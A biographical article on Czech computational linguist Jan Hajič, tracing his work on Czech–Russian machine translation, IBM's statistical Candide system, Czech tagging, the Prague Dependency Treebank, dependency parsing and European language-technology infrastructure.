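# Jan Hajič: Computational Linguist and Coordinator of European Language Technology

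## Education, early machine translation and IBM, 1979–1993

Jan Hajič (born 1960) is a Czech computational linguist and a professor at Charles University in Prague. Colleagues know him mainly for the Prague Dependency Treebank, a collection of Czech texts in which annotators marked the grammatical structure of every sentence. Since February 2025 he has also coordinated OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded project. He told UK Forum, the university's magazine, that its goal is a language model that can compete with existing ones and works very well for all European languages.

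Computational linguistics is the study of human language with computers. It involves writing programs that analyse, translate or produce sentences, and working out the theories of grammar those programs need. In *Machine Translation in the Czech Republic* (1995), Hajič dated the first translation experiments in Prague to the late 1950s. Charles University's Laboratory of Algebraic Linguistics followed in the early 1960s, and by ÚFAL's own account, the Institute of Formal and Applied Linguistics (ÚFAL) took over the laboratory's research and teaching in 1990. Its founder was the linguist Petr Sgall, who understood natural language as a formal mathematical structure, as the university wrote when he died in 2019. Hajič studied computer science at the university from 1979 to 1984, before the institute existed under that name. His mother is the linguist Eva Hajičová, a senior figure at ÚFAL.

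Czech is harder for a program to process than English, partly because of inflection, the changes in a word's form that show case, number, gender or person. A dictionary lists each word under one form, its lemma. The lemma *žena* ("woman") has ten distinct forms, most of which correspond to just *woman* or *women* in English. One form can also have many readings. In *Machine Translation of Very Close Languages*, Hajič, Hric and Kubon (2000) counted 27 for the adjective *jarní* ("spring", as in spring weather).

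Word order is the other difficulty. Because word endings carry so much of the grammar, Czech speakers can move words around fairly freely, usually to shift the emphasis, so a program that takes the first noun for the subject will often be wrong. Teaching slides from Masaryk University in Brno show the question "Do you know that they make flour out of coffee?" in six versions, one for each order of "flour", "make" and "out of coffee".

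### Translating Czech manuals into Russian

Hajič's first job was at the Research Institute of Mathematical Machines in Prague. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he was there from 1984 to 1991, managing a small research team and working on translation from Czech into Russian. The translations were needed because Comecon, the Soviet-led economic bloc, required Russian documentation for mainframe operating systems. The institute had developed one such system, DOS-4, which had 78 manuals, with more on the way. In *RUSLAN*, Hajič (1987) estimated the demand at 500 to 1,000 pages a year.

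The institute and the Charles University linguists began work on the translation system, RUSLAN, in mid-1985. The linguists took part because they wanted to test Sgall's theory, Functional Generative Description, which represents the meaning of a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on.

In a rule-based system of this kind, people write down what they know about the two languages as dictionary entries and grammar rules. The program does not learn from examples, but applies these entries and rules to one sentence at a time. An invented example of such a sentence is *Nový program běží* ("The new program is running").

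1. The program reads the text from tape and cuts it into sentences. This proved the hardest part of preparing the text, because a full stop does not always end a sentence. In tests the program missed one boundary per 100 pages of introductory manuals, and one per 30 to 50 pages of reference manuals.
2. Morphological analysis looks up every stem that could lie behind each word and keeps all the possible readings. *Program*, for instance, could be a subject or an object.
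3. Syntactic analysis links the words: *nový* depends on *program*, and *program* on *běží*. The verb's dictionary entry lists the companions it needs (its valency frame) and the kinds of thing they may be (semantic features).
4. Generation turns the linked structure into a list of Russian words in a suitable order and passes grammatical properties from each word to its dependents. *Program* is masculine in Czech but *programma* is feminine in Russian, so "new" has to become feminine as well.
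5. Morphological synthesis supplies the Russian endings, and the program writes the text back to tape with its original formatting.

The designers relied on the close relationship between Czech and Russian. They began with almost no transfer stage, the component that in other systems converts the structure of one language into that of the other. They also left many ambiguities unresolved, reasoning that a Russian sentence could be ambiguous in the same way as its Czech original. By March 1987 the morphological analysis worked, the syntax was still in development, and the team had a translation of the first three pages of one manual. Hajič expected the output to be worth correcting by the end of 1988 and to need no more correction than a human translation by 1990.

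The system fell short of its goal. Hajič and colleagues later reported that it translated about 40% of sentences correctly, made minor errors in another 40%, and left the remaining 20% needing heavy editing or a fresh translation. They gave no sample size, so these figures are rough. By their account, when a word was missing from the dictionary, the analysis of the whole sentence usually failed, because the entries also held the syntactic information. The semantic features did more harm than good. For example, the lexicographers had allowed only living beings as the subject of "to run", but the manuals often described programs and systems as running. Each such entry was easy to correct, but there were far too many to correct them all.

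Word order also caused trouble. In *Soubor se nepodařilo otevřít* ("It was not possible to open the file"), the word for "file" comes first and depends on "to open" at the end, with the main verb in between. Such crossing links make up only 1.7% of all links, but one Czech sentence in three has at least one, and the programming formalism behind RUSLAN could not handle them. The close relationship between Czech and Russian helped less than the team had hoped. The verb "to be" needed special treatment because Russian has three equivalents for it, one of which is to leave the verb out. Hajič and colleagues concluded that this kind of system translates about equally well between close and distant languages, which undercuts the premise of the project. Funding ended in 1990, with Comecon gone.

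It is hard to say how much of RUSLAN was Hajič's own work. He wrote the 1987 description of the whole system, but in it he credits Karel Oliva with the detailed account of the syntactic analysis. Oliva also described the dictionary in *The Role of the Lexicon in a Semi-Direct MT System*, and Bemova, Oliva and Panevova (1988) described the linguistic groundwork in *Some Problems of Machine Translation Between Closely Related Languages*.

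Hajič and Drózd (1990) built a spelling-checker for Czech and similar languages. Most checkers of the time compared each word in a text with a stored list of word forms. That works for English but fails for a language in which every word has many forms. The RUSLAN manuals, about 1.5 million words on a narrow subject, contained 53,000 different forms. Hajič and Drózd found a way to describe the inflection itself, so that the dictionary could store words instead of forms. Their program ran at an average speed compared with English checkers. Hajič also worked on Czech inflection through a morphological dictionary, which he and Hana Skoumalová started in 1988 and expanded until 1999.

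### Statistical translation at IBM

Frederick Jelinek, a Czech-born specialist in speech recognition, invited Hajič to IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York. Hajič worked there from 1991 to 1993 as a visiting researcher on Candide, a French-to-English translation system that the US defence research agency helped to fund. Unlike RUSLAN's designers, Candide's designers estimated everything from existing translations and wrote no grammar of French or rules for turning it into English.

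Before Hajič arrived, Jelinek and seven colleagues had set out the method in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990). They traced the basic idea to a suggestion by the mathematician Warren Weaver in 1949. Weaver had lacked fast computers and enough text. The IBM group found the text in Hansard, the record of the Canadian parliament, which the law requires in both French and English. According to The Walrus, a tape with fourteen years of debates reached the research centre, and nobody is quite sure even now who sent it or whether they had permission. The IBM researchers wrote only that they had obtained about 100 million words of English, with the matching French, from the Canadian government. By comparing sentence lengths, they extracted some three million pairs of sentences, about 99% of which were real translations of each other.

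Given a French sentence *f*, the system should produce the English sentence *e* that is most probable given *f*. Bayes' theorem rewrites that probability:

P(e | f) = P(e) × P(f | e) / P(f)

The French sentence is fixed, so P(f) is the same for every candidate and can be ignored. The task is then to find the *e* that maximises P(e) × P(f | e). A language model, which assigns probabilities to sequences of words, gives P(e), the probability of the English sentence. A translation model gives P(f | e), the probability of the French as a translation of that English. Reversing the direction of translation allows the translation model to handle English grammar crudely, because the language model assigns a low probability to bad English.

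Suppose the French is *J'ai faim*, literally "I have hunger", and there are two candidates. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate *e* | P(e), language model | P(f \| e), translation model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have hunger | 0.000001 | 0.20 | 0.0000002 |
| I am hungry | 0.00002 | 0.05 | 0.000001 |

The translation model gives the idiomatic version, "I am hungry", a quarter of the literal version's probability, but the language model gives it twenty times the literal version's probability. "I am hungry" is therefore chosen, because its product of the two probabilities is five times as large.

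Candide's main language model was a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. To estimate the probabilities, the researchers counted three-word sequences in English text. Berger, Brown and colleagues (1994) reported in *The Candide System for Machine Translation* that the training text had about 75 million different sequences, of which some 54 million occurred exactly once. Because most sequences were rare, the group blended these counts with counts of word pairs and single words. Even this simple model captures a good deal of English. In an earlier test, the IBM researchers scrambled 38 short sentences and had a trigram model pick the most probable word order. It restored 24 sentences exactly and another eight with the meaning intact.

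The translation model in the 1990 paper has three sets of probabilities: that a given English word yields a given French word, that it yields zero, one, two or more French words (its "fertility"), and that a word moves to a different place in the sentence. Nobody had marked which words in Hansard corresponded to each other, so the group estimated the probabilities in rounds. At the start, every French word was an equally likely translation of every English word. In each round, the program weighted all possible ways of matching the words in a sentence pair by their current probability, then used the weighted counts of the matches as new estimates. Words that often appeared in the same sentence pairs gained probability. After training, *the* went to *le* with probability 0.61 and to *la* with 0.18. *Hear* went to *bravo* with probability 0.99, because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!"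 where French speakers shout "Bravo!" That translation is correct for parliament but useless almost anywhere else, which shows the risk of relying on a system that learns only from its training text.

In 1990, Brown and colleagues tested their system on 73 new sentences, with a vocabulary of 1,000 English words, and rated 48% of the output as reasonable. The standard was lenient, since more than a third of those were possible translations that differed in meaning from the official one. The group later trained its Candide system on 2.2 million sentence pairs, and it improved quickly. In the group's own test on 100 short Hansard sentences, Candide got 45 right in 1992 and 62 in 1993. The US defence research agency's evaluation compared it with Systran, a commercial system that some people thought was the best in the world. In 1993 Candide scored higher than Systran for fluency (0.580 against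 0.540) but lower for adequacy, a measure of how much of the original sense survived (0.670 against 0.743). Translators who worked from Candide's drafts took about 63% as long as they did unaided.

The computer scientist Yorick Wilks, in *Stone Soup and the French Room* (1994), granted that the approach had done better than many sceptics expected, but argued that it was less novel than its proponents suggested and that the purely statistical system had not equalled Systran. The adequacy scores support him on Systran, but the fluency scores do not. He also asked what "purely statistical" could mean, which was a good question by 1994 because the system had begun to use some of the linguists' methods. The first version had treated *va* and *vont*, two forms of the French verb "to go", as unrelated words. The later one replaced inflected verbs with the infinitive and a tense marker, and reordered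 some English phrases to resemble French.

### Dictionaries as data

Hajič did not co-write the 1994 overview of Candide, which has nine authors. The clearest evidence of what he worked on is *But Dictionaries Are Data Too* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1993), a short paper he wrote with six IBM colleagues. It describes rule-based systems as relying on information "cajoled fact by reluctant fact from the minds of human experts", a description that also fits RUSLAN. It then shows how a statistical system can still use a bilingual dictionary.

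The difficulty is that a dictionary gives no frequencies. It lists *toundra* as the French for *tundra* without any hint of how often the lexicographer met the pair. The paper therefore imagines how an entry comes about: the lexicographer collects a random number of uses of an English word *e*, each with its French translation, and lists every translation that turned up at least once. If the number of uses follows a Poisson distribution (the standard one for counts of independent events) with mean λ, the probability of an entry is

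exp(−λ) × the product, over each listed translation *f*, of (exp(λ × p(f | e)) − 1)

where p(f | e) comes from the translation model. Training can then look for the numbers that best explain Hansard and the dictionary together.

In that training, each dictionary pair counts as if the lexicographer had seen it a certain number of times. If the model predicts *m* sightings in advance, the pair gets the weight m / (1 − exp(−m)). For m = 5 the weight is 5.03, so the dictionary entry barely changes the predicted count. For m = 0.1 it is 1.05. The weight never falls below 1, because a translation has to be seen at least once to be included in the dictionary.

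Rare words gained the most from the dictionary. With Hansard alone, *tundra* was translated as *toundra* with probability 0.233, and the most likely number of French words for it to produce was three. Candide tended to match rare words with stray French words that had no better match. With the dictionary added, the probability of *toundra* rose to 0.665, and a single French word became by far the most likely outcome. *Jungle* improved similarly, from 0.277 to 0.442. The paper gives only sample words like these and does not test whether translations of whole sentences improved.

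Hajič left IBM in 1993, the same year the Prague group resumed work on English–Czech translation on a smaller scale. In 1995 he described the new experiments, in which the group parsed English and Czech sentences into Sgall's dependency structures and then tried to extract the correspondences between them automatically. He expected statistical methods to work better on these structures than on plain strings of words, because the structures link related words however far apart they are in the sentence.

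## Tagging, treebanks and parsing for Czech, from 1993

Before anyone could apply statistics to dependency structures, a program had to produce those structures from plain Czech text. Much of Hajič's research after his return from IBM addressed this problem, which involves both tagging and parsing. Tagging finds each word's lemma and grammatical properties, and parsing links the words into a dependency tree. Statistical taggers and parsers learn from text that people have already analysed, so Hajič and his colleagues had to produce such text too.

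### One sentence, from words to tree

Take *Poslanci schválili jen rozpočet* ("The deputies approved only the budget"). The program begins by looking up every reading that each word could have.

| Word | Possible lemmas | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| poslanci | *poslanec* ("deputy") | plural nominative, vocative or instrumental; singular dative or locative |
| schválili | *schválit* ("to approve") | past tense, masculine animate plural |
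| jen | *jen* ("only") or *jen* ("yen") | particle; noun in the nominative or accusative singular |
| rozpočet | *rozpočet* ("budget") | nominative or accusative singular |

*A Statistical Parser for Czech* by Collins, Hajič and colleagues (1999) gives the five readings of *poslanci*, and *Tagging Inflective Languages* by Hajič and Barbora Hladká (1998) gives the three of *jen*. The four words allow 5 × 1 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations, but only one fits the context. The verb is plural, so its subject must be plural too, which makes *poslanci* a nominative plural. *Rozpočet* is singular, so it must be the accusative object. The yen makes no sense between the verb and its object, so *jen* means "only".

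The program writes each reading as a tag of 15 characters, one for each grammatical category, with a hyphen where a category does not apply. The tag for *poslanci* is NNMP1-----A----. Hlaváčová, Mikulová and colleagues (2026), in *MorfFlex*, list the categories:

| Position | Category | Value for *poslanci* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Part of speech | N, noun |
| 2 | Detailed part of speech | N, noun |
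| 3 | Gender | M, masculine animate |
| 4 | Number | P, plural |
| 5 | Case | 1, nominative |
| 6 | Gender of the possessor (for words such as "his") | - |
| 7 | Number of the possessor | - |
| 8 | Person (first, second or third) | - |
| 9 | Tense | - |
| 10 | Degree (as in "big", "bigger", "biggest") | - |
| 11 | Negation | A, affirmative |
| 12 | Voice | - |
| 13 | Verbal aspect | - |
| 14 | Aggregate (two words fused into one) | - |
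| 15 | Variant, style or abbreviation | - |

Tags in the 1990s had only 13 positions, without verbal aspect and aggregates. With the tags settled, the parser attaches each word to the word it depends on:

```
schválili (approved)
├── poslanci (deputies): subject
└── rozpočet (budget): object
    └── jen (only)
```

### Learning thousands of tags

In *Morphological Tagging*, Hajič (2000) wrote that English tagsets usually have 40 to 75 tags. Czech adjectives alone have 336 possible combinations of four genders, two numbers, seven cases, three degrees of comparison and two polarities. Hajič and Hladká counted 3,127 plausible tags for Czech as a whole.

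Many taggers of the time estimated how likely one tag was to follow another. There are 2,500 possible pairs with 50 tags and almost 9.8 million with 3,127. Hajič and Hladká had about 130,000 tokens of hand-tagged newspaper and magazine text, so nearly all of those 9.8 million pairs would never occur in it. They therefore predicted each category separately.

1. The dictionary supplies the possible tags of a word, and the program splits them by category. For *jen*, the part of speech is noun or particle, and the case is nominative, accusative or none.
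2. Each set of options has its own statistical model. The model for nominative or accusative learns from every word in the training text with that ambiguity, whatever its gender or number, so it has far more examples than any single tag would.
3. The model weighs clues from the context, such as the next word or the cases that the nearest preceding preposition allows.
4. The program puts the chosen values back together. In one version it also excludes combinations that cannot exist in Czech.

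In the third step, the probability of a value *y* in a context *x* is

p(y | x) = exp(Σ λᵢ fᵢ(y, x)) / Z(x)

Each *fᵢ* is 1 if a clue is present and 0 if not, λᵢ is its weight, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To get a weight, Hajič and Hladká took the share of cases in which the value was right when the clue was present, multiplied it by the number of options, and took the logarithm. Suppose the choice is between accusative and locative, and two clues are both present, one that goes with the accusative 90% of the time and another that does so 80% of the time. The accusative scores 1.8 × 1.6 = 2.88 and the locative 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the accusative gets a probability of 97%. This treats the clues as independent, which they rarely are. Hajič and Hladká accepted the crude weights because training was far faster and they thought the choice of clues mattered much more. The program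 picked the clues that removed the most errors from the training text.

They ran the tagger on the Czech abstract of their paper and marked the tagging errors. It tagged 77 of 85 tokens correctly, about 91%. Most of the errors were in case, gender or number.

That sample is tiny, but a larger test gave a similar figure. In 1999–2000 Hajič was an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, on leave from Prague. He adapted the tagger to five languages, using translations of George Orwell's *1984*. In Czech it mistagged 18.8% of words with only the vocabulary of its training text, and 9.6% with a separate dictionary added. For English newspaper text the error rates were 9.2% and 3.6%. Without the separate dictionary, the tagger got the part of speech wrong for 3.7% of Czech words and 5.6% of English ones, so part-of-speech errors do not explain the higher overall error rate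 in Czech.

Hajič concluded that for such languages a good dictionary was more useful than extra annotated text. With the dictionary, 5,000 words of training text gave a lower error rate (17.3%) than the full 87,000 tokens without it. The comparison somewhat overstates the dictionary's benefit, because the project that tagged the novel had also compiled the dictionary, which therefore covered almost every word in the test.

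His own dictionary, which began as the basis of the spelling-checker, is now called MorfFlex. In 1998 it had about 228,000 lemmas and could analyse some 20 million word forms. According to Hlaváčová and colleagues, it now has 1,058,079 lemmas and 126.9 million entries, each consisting of a form, a lemma and a tag. Its editors maintain about 450,000 lines of source data, from which rules generate the entries. The single line for *létat* ("to fly") produces 3,096 entries, including those for derived words such as the noun and the adjective "flying".

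### The Prague Dependency Treebank

Work on the Prague Dependency Treebank (PDT) began in the mid-1990s. Its model was the Penn Treebank, an English collection in which annotators had grouped words into phrases. The Prague group marked dependencies instead, following Sgall's Functional Generative Description. The theory describes a sentence as a set of linked layers that lead from its form to its meaning, and the treebank has three of them:

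- **Morphology.** Every token has a lemma and a tag.
- **Surface syntax.** Every token, including punctuation, has a place in a dependency tree and a function such as subject or object.
- **Deep syntax.** Only content words have places in the tree, with roles such as Actor and Patient. Prepositions and auxiliary verbs become properties of other words.

The passive shows the difference between the two kinds of syntax. In *Rozpočet byl schválen poslanci* ("The budget was approved by the deputies"), the budget is the subject on the surface, but in the deep tree it is still the Patient and the deputies are still the Actor. Annotators also add nodes to the deep tree for what a speaker leaves out, such as "they" in *Schválili rozpočet* ("They approved the budget"), which has no word for it in Czech. The deep tree also records which expressions refer to the same thing and how clauses relate, for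 example as reason and result.

Kakkonen, in *Dependency Treebanks* (2006), described the annotation process, in which a different group handled each layer. For morphology, two annotators each chose a tag from a list that a program offered, and a third settled their disagreements. In the data for the 1998 tagger, the first two disagreed on about 5% of tokens, mostly because of simple slips. For surface syntax, annotators drew about the first 19,000 trees by hand.

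Hajič devised the tagset, built the dictionary and in 1998 wrote an early description of the treebank. The theory came from Sgall and his colleagues, and many people did the annotation. The current edition credits 45 people, with Hajič first and the others in alphabetical order.

Hajič, Bejček and colleagues (2020) traced the treebank's editions in *Prague Dependency Treebank*. The first, in 2001, had morphology and surface syntax, with only a small preview of the deep layer. The second, in 2006, added that layer in full. Later editions up to 2018 corrected and enriched the annotation of the same texts. In 2020 the group combined the treebank with three other Czech treebanks in a consolidated edition. A parser still produced the surface trees for everything except the original newspaper and magazine texts.

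In edition 2.0, annotators have done all of these trees by hand. Mikulová, Mírovský and colleagues (2026), in *Prague Dependency Treebank*, a paper from June 2026 with Hajič among its seven authors, give the sizes in tokens:

| Texts | Morphology | Surface syntax | Deep syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech newspapers and magazines | 1,957,150 | 1,503,637 | 833,180 |
| *Wall Street Journal* in Czech translation | 1,152,289 | 1,152,289 | 1,152,289 |
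| Speech, including testimonies of Holocaust survivors | 742,316 | 742,316 | 742,316 |
| Translations of text that users typed into a website | 33,836 | 33,836 | 33,836 |
| Total | 3,885,591 | 3,432,078 | 2,761,621 |

Anyone can download it from LINDAT/CLARIAH-CZ, the national research infrastructure that Hajič directs.

### Two parsers

In 1998, before his post at Johns Hopkins, Hajič led a team at a summer workshop there that adapted a statistical parser Michael Collins had written for English. Collins's parser builds each phrase outwards from its main word, adding dependents on the left until it generates a stop symbol, then doing the same on the right. Each step has a probability, and the parser looks for the tree whose probabilities have the highest product. Because the parser works with phrases, the team first had to convert the treebank's dependencies into phrase trees.

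Collins and colleagues trained the parser on 19,000 sentences and tested it on about 3,500 others. With the simplest conversion, it attached 72.3% of tokens to the right word. The largest gain, 2.6 percentage points on the development data, came from correcting how the conversion handled coordination. In the PDT, "and" is the head of "dogs and cats", so the simple conversion labelled the whole phrase as a conjunction and hid that it behaved like a noun. Better handling of relative clauses added another 1.5 points. The final parser reached 80.0%, against 91% for English, but Collins and colleagues pointed out that the English parser had more than twice as much training data and an easier kind of text.

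The size of the tagset caused trouble here as well. The parser did best with 58 tags, which for most words recorded only the part of speech and the case. Adding gender, number and person did not improve the results, probably because it left too few examples of each tag.

The treebank's annotators then corrected the parser's trees instead of drawing their own. This saves work, but Kakkonen warned that annotators may accept a parser's suggestions without checking them carefully enough.

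Collins's parser could not produce crossing dependencies, which RUSLAN had also failed to handle. A tree has no crossings if each word and all its direct and indirect dependents form an unbroken stretch of the sentence. English has crossings too, as in "John saw a dog yesterday which was a Yorkshire Terrier", but they are more common in Czech. In the PDT, 23% of sentences have at least one.

McDonald, Pereira and colleagues, in *Non-projective Dependency Parsing using Spanning Tree Algorithms* (2005), found a simple way to allow them. Hajič was the last of the four authors, and the training method came from McDonald's earlier work. The parser gives a score to every possible link between two words, and the score of a tree *y* for a sentence *x* is the sum over its links:

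s(x, y) = Σ s(i, j), for every link from head *i* to dependent *j* in *y*

Each link's score is itself a weighted sum of features, such as the two words and their tags. In training, the program adjusts the weights so that the correct tree outscores a wrong one by at least the number of words that the wrong tree attaches incorrectly. Parsing then means finding the tree with the highest total. The paper's example is "John saw Mary", with an artificial root above the sentence:

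| Head | John | saw | Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| root | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| John | – | 20 | 3 |
| saw | 30 | – | 30 |
| Mary | 11 | 0 | – |

The algorithm first gives each word its highest-scoring head, which is "saw" for both "John" and "Mary" (30 each) and "John" for "saw" (20). "John" and "saw" then depend on each other and nothing connects them to the root, so the algorithm treats them as a single unit and compares the ways into it. Entering from the root scores 10 + 30 = 40 through "saw" and 9 + 20 = 29 through "John", while entering from "Mary" scores at most 31. The algorithm therefore links the root to "saw" and keeps "saw" as the head of "John" and "Mary". This tree scores 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, and the next best scores 59.

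The algorithm never checks whether links cross, so it can find trees with crossing links, and it needs fewer steps than one that must prevent them. On the PDT it attached 84.4% of words correctly, against 83.3% for a similar parser that didn't allow crossings. The gap was much wider on sentences that needed crossings, at 81.5% against 74.8%. For English, where no test trees had crossing links, McDonald and colleagues found the new method slightly worse (90.2% against 90.9%).

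Neural parsers have since far exceeded these scores. The one that Mikulová and colleagues trained on the new edition correctly attaches 95.2% of tokens in the newspaper and magazine texts, and for 92.8% it also gets the grammatical function right. Its tagging accuracy on these texts is 98.5%. It makes fewer than a third as many attachment errors as the 2005 parser, though the test texts are not identical.

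Hajič's dictionary is still part of that system. In *Open-Source Web Service with Morphological Dictionary-Supplemented Deep Learning for Morphosyntactic Analysis*, Straka and Straková (2024) found that 49% of the wrong lemmas from an earlier version of the neural network were not in the dictionary. For example, the network produced the non-existent *úhlo* for a form of *úhel* ("angle"). They made the program discard any analysis that the dictionary ruled out, which corrected 1,692 of 4,689 lemma errors and introduced 143 new ones.

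### Common standards and the future of annotation

By the 2000s many languages had treebanks, but each followed its own conventions, which made it hard to compare parsers across languages. One remedy was the shared task, a competition in which every team gets the same data and test. Hajič was first author of the overview of the 2009 shared task at CoNLL, a conference on language learning by computers. That task covered syntax and meaning in several languages. He also co-wrote the overviews of the 2017, 2018 and 2019 tasks.

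The tasks of 2017 and 2018 used Universal Dependencies, a common annotation scheme for many languages. Hajič co-wrote its 2014 guidelines and, with eight others, *Universal Dependencies v2* (2020). Adopting the scheme meant giving up some Prague conventions, such as treating "and" rather than "dogs" as the head of "dogs and cats". The project's *UD Czech PDT* credits Daniel Zeman and Hajič with bringing the Prague treebank into its collection, where it has been since the first release. Now that the text of edition 2.0 has also been converted, Czech has more data there than any other language. Hajič's son, who has the same name, co-wrote a 2015 paper with him on parsing these treebanks with neural networks.

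Large language models can work with Czech without tags or trees, which raises the question of what this annotation is still for. Hlaváčová and colleagues, including Hajič, concede that applications now need hand-annotated data only in exceptional cases, but they still consider a formal, reusable description of a language worth pursuing. Mikulová and colleagues go further, writing that language models remain far from truly understanding language and that basic linguistic research is therefore essential. This is largely a conviction, since they propose no test of understanding.

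Their parsing results are firmer evidence for a narrower claim, that annotation still helps a parser with unfamiliar kinds of text. On the translations of users' texts, adding the new hand-annotated trees raised the share of correct attachments from 84.2% to 91.4%. The score did not change on newspapers and magazines, which already had such trees. The improvement matters only to people who want a parser. For edition 3.0, the group has begun to mark event types and the relations between clauses that no connecting word expresses.

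## Research infrastructure and European projects, 2003–2025

Hajič became an associate professor at Charles University in 2003 and a full professor in 2008. By his own account, he was director of ÚFAL from 2003 to 2012 and has been deputy director since. Barbora Hladká, who built the 1998 tagger with him and has run the institute since 2021, dates his term from 2001 to 2011 in *ÚFAL Not-so-Big Meeting* (2025). UK Forum mistakenly called Hajič the institute's head in March 2025. The faculty had chosen Hladká for the post again in November 2024, as it announced in Charles University's *Výsledek výběrového řízení na obsazení pracovních nebo funkčních míst* (2024), and the staff directory lists Hajič as deputy director.

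ÚFAL grew quickly while he was in charge. According to Vidová Hladká's plan for the institute, *Nástin koncepce rozvoje Ústavu formální a aplikované lingvistiky MFF UK* (2024), it had 16 new projects in the ten years to 2002 and 78 in the next ten, 15 of them with EU money. Another 202 followed under his successors by September 2024. By then ÚFAL had 92 employees and paid about 80% of their wages from project grants. Between 2013 and 2024, 48% of its researchers' applications to the Czech Science Foundation succeeded, while the foundation's overall success rate did not exceed about 33% in any year from 2010 to 2020.

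Hajič was general chair of the 2010 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference, and programme co-chair of Coling, another large conference, in 2014. He joined the scientific council of Charles University in 2018 and that of the Czech Science Foundation in 2023. His honours up to June 2024 all came from his own university: silver medals in 2001 and 2015, an honorary medal in 2021, and the Donatio Universitatis Carolinae, an award for leading researchers, in 2022.

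### LINDAT/CLARIAH-CZ

Hajič has led the national infrastructure LINDAT/CLARIAH-CZ since 2010. It is the largest single source of project wages at ÚFAL, providing about 20% of the total. It compares its repository to a library for linguistic data and tools. The repository includes Universal Dependencies 2.2, the July 2018 edition of the multilingual treebank collection.

1. The collection's editors upload the files to the repository, which ÚFAL hosts, and describe them: title, authors, languages and so on.
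2. They attach a licence. Many groups contributed treebanks, so the terms differ from one treebank to the next, and some rule out commercial use.
3. The repository assigns a permanent identifier called a Handle, in this case 11234/1-2837. A separate service looks up where the files for that number currently are, so a citation still works after the repository moves to another server. A new edition gets a new number. The edition of November 2015 is still 11234/1-1548, and a researcher can therefore repeat an old experiment on exactly the same data.
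4. Other people use the data. The 2018 parsing competition ran on this edition, and ÚFAL trains its program UDPipe on the collection. UDPipe tags and parses text in more than 100 languages. Users can download it, call it from their own software or paste a few sentences into a web page. Companies that want to use ÚFAL's tools commercially negotiate a licence with a separate firm, CUIP.

The repository belongs to CLARIN, a European network for language data whose members are countries. CLARIN's *LINDAT/CLARIAH-CZ* entry lists it as a certified technical centre and centre of expertise, and as a holder of the CoreTrustSeal, a quality mark for data archives. Hajič has sat on CLARIN's committee for technical centres since 2012. The infrastructure also joined DARIAH, the European network for the digital humanities, by merging with its Czech counterpart in that field. It also takes part in a network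 for Holocaust research.

The number of partners rose from four in 2010 to 15 by January 2024 (Hajič, 2024, *LINDAT/CLARIAH-CZ Large Research Infrastructure*) and to 17 by September 2025. They include universities, institutes of the Academy of Sciences, the National Library, the National Gallery, the National Film Archive and the Terezín Memorial. The film archive keeps its openly available historical films in the repository, where visitors can play them directly.

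The most impressive usage figure in Hajič's overview, 40 million accesses a year, is for an online reference book on the Czech language that one partner, the Institute of the Czech Language, runs with Masaryk University. The network therefore includes a service with a very large audience, but the figure doesn't measure how many researchers use the data repository, and one person can account for many accesses.

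*UFAL's projects (and longer-term financial/grant outlook)* (Hajič, 2025) gives the budget as about €2.6 million a year for all 17 partners, of which some €800,000 pays salaries at ÚFAL. A related project supplied about €700,000 in 2024–2026 for graphics processors, networking and storage, which Hajič described as key to computing at the whole institute.

The current funding runs out at the end of 2026. The Czech education ministry (MŠMT) had 44 large infrastructures evaluated before deciding which to support from 2027 to 2034. Under MŠMT's *Methodology for International Peer-Review Assessment of Large Research Infrastructures*, panels of mostly foreign experts score each one from 0 to 5. They consider, among other things, user numbers, budgets and 50 of the best results users achieved in 2020–2024. The infrastructures were due to receive their results by mid-May 2026, and the government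 is due to decide on funding by the end of the year.

In September 2025, before the evaluation began, Hajič told his colleagues that funding after 2026 was "unclear". He expected the national budget for infrastructures to stay flat, which he considered effectively a 30% cut. He also warned of a substantial loss of funding in 2029, because nearly all of ÚFAL's large projects finish by the end of 2028.

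### Comparing programs with people

In his 2024 overview, Hajič listed machine translation from English to Czech and French "at human level of accuracy" among the services. Six months earlier, he and eleven co-authors had published *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), which explains why such comparisons deserve suspicion. The paper, on natural language understanding (NLU), won an outstanding paper award at that year's ACL meeting. Simone Tedeschi is listed first and Roberto Navigli last, with the others in alphabetical order, so the order doesn't indicate how much Hajič contributed.

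Tedeschi and colleagues examined two well-known benchmarks: SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and SQuAD, in which a program answers questions about a passage of text. Language models had overtaken the human scores on both. The paper identifies several problems with the comparison:

- The programs answered every question in the test, but the people often answered only a small sample.
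- The human scores often came from crowd workers, and the benchmarks' creators did not always report who they were or what they earned. Such scores may be well below what motivated, well-prepared people could achieve.
- Some of the reference answers were wrong. A program trained on data with the same kinds of error can learn to reproduce them, while a careful person loses the point.
- Programs could pick up accidental clues in the data, such as a word that happens to occur mostly with one answer, and get the answer right without understanding the question.

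The first problem alone can make a narrow win inconclusive. If people answer 90 out of 100 sampled questions correctly, the margin of error on their score is about six percentage points either way, so a score of 91% on the full test doesn't show that a program is better than they are.

These criticisms still apply in 2026 to any benchmark that reports a human score next to a model's. They give less reason to doubt what current models can do, because a faulty human baseline can explain a lead of one or two points but not a very large one. Some results also need no human baseline, such as a model's proof of an open conjecture that a computer has checked. The criticisms do apply to translation, since someone has to judge the quality. Hajič's slide does not identify the texts or translators behind "human level", although a slide for an advisory board would not usually include that detail.

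### Unequal support for European languages

The SuperGLUE and SQuAD benchmarks are in English. Many other European languages had far fewer systems to test. Hajič worked on this problem through META-NET, a European network of language-technology centres whose executive board he has chaired since 2015.

In 2012 META-NET published a series of white papers on 30 European languages, and Hajič co-wrote the Czech volume. Experts rated each language in four areas: machine translation, speech, text analysis, and the supply of data and tools. They put 21 of the 30 languages in the lowest category, "weak or no support", in at least one area. No language reached the top category, and only English reached the one below it.

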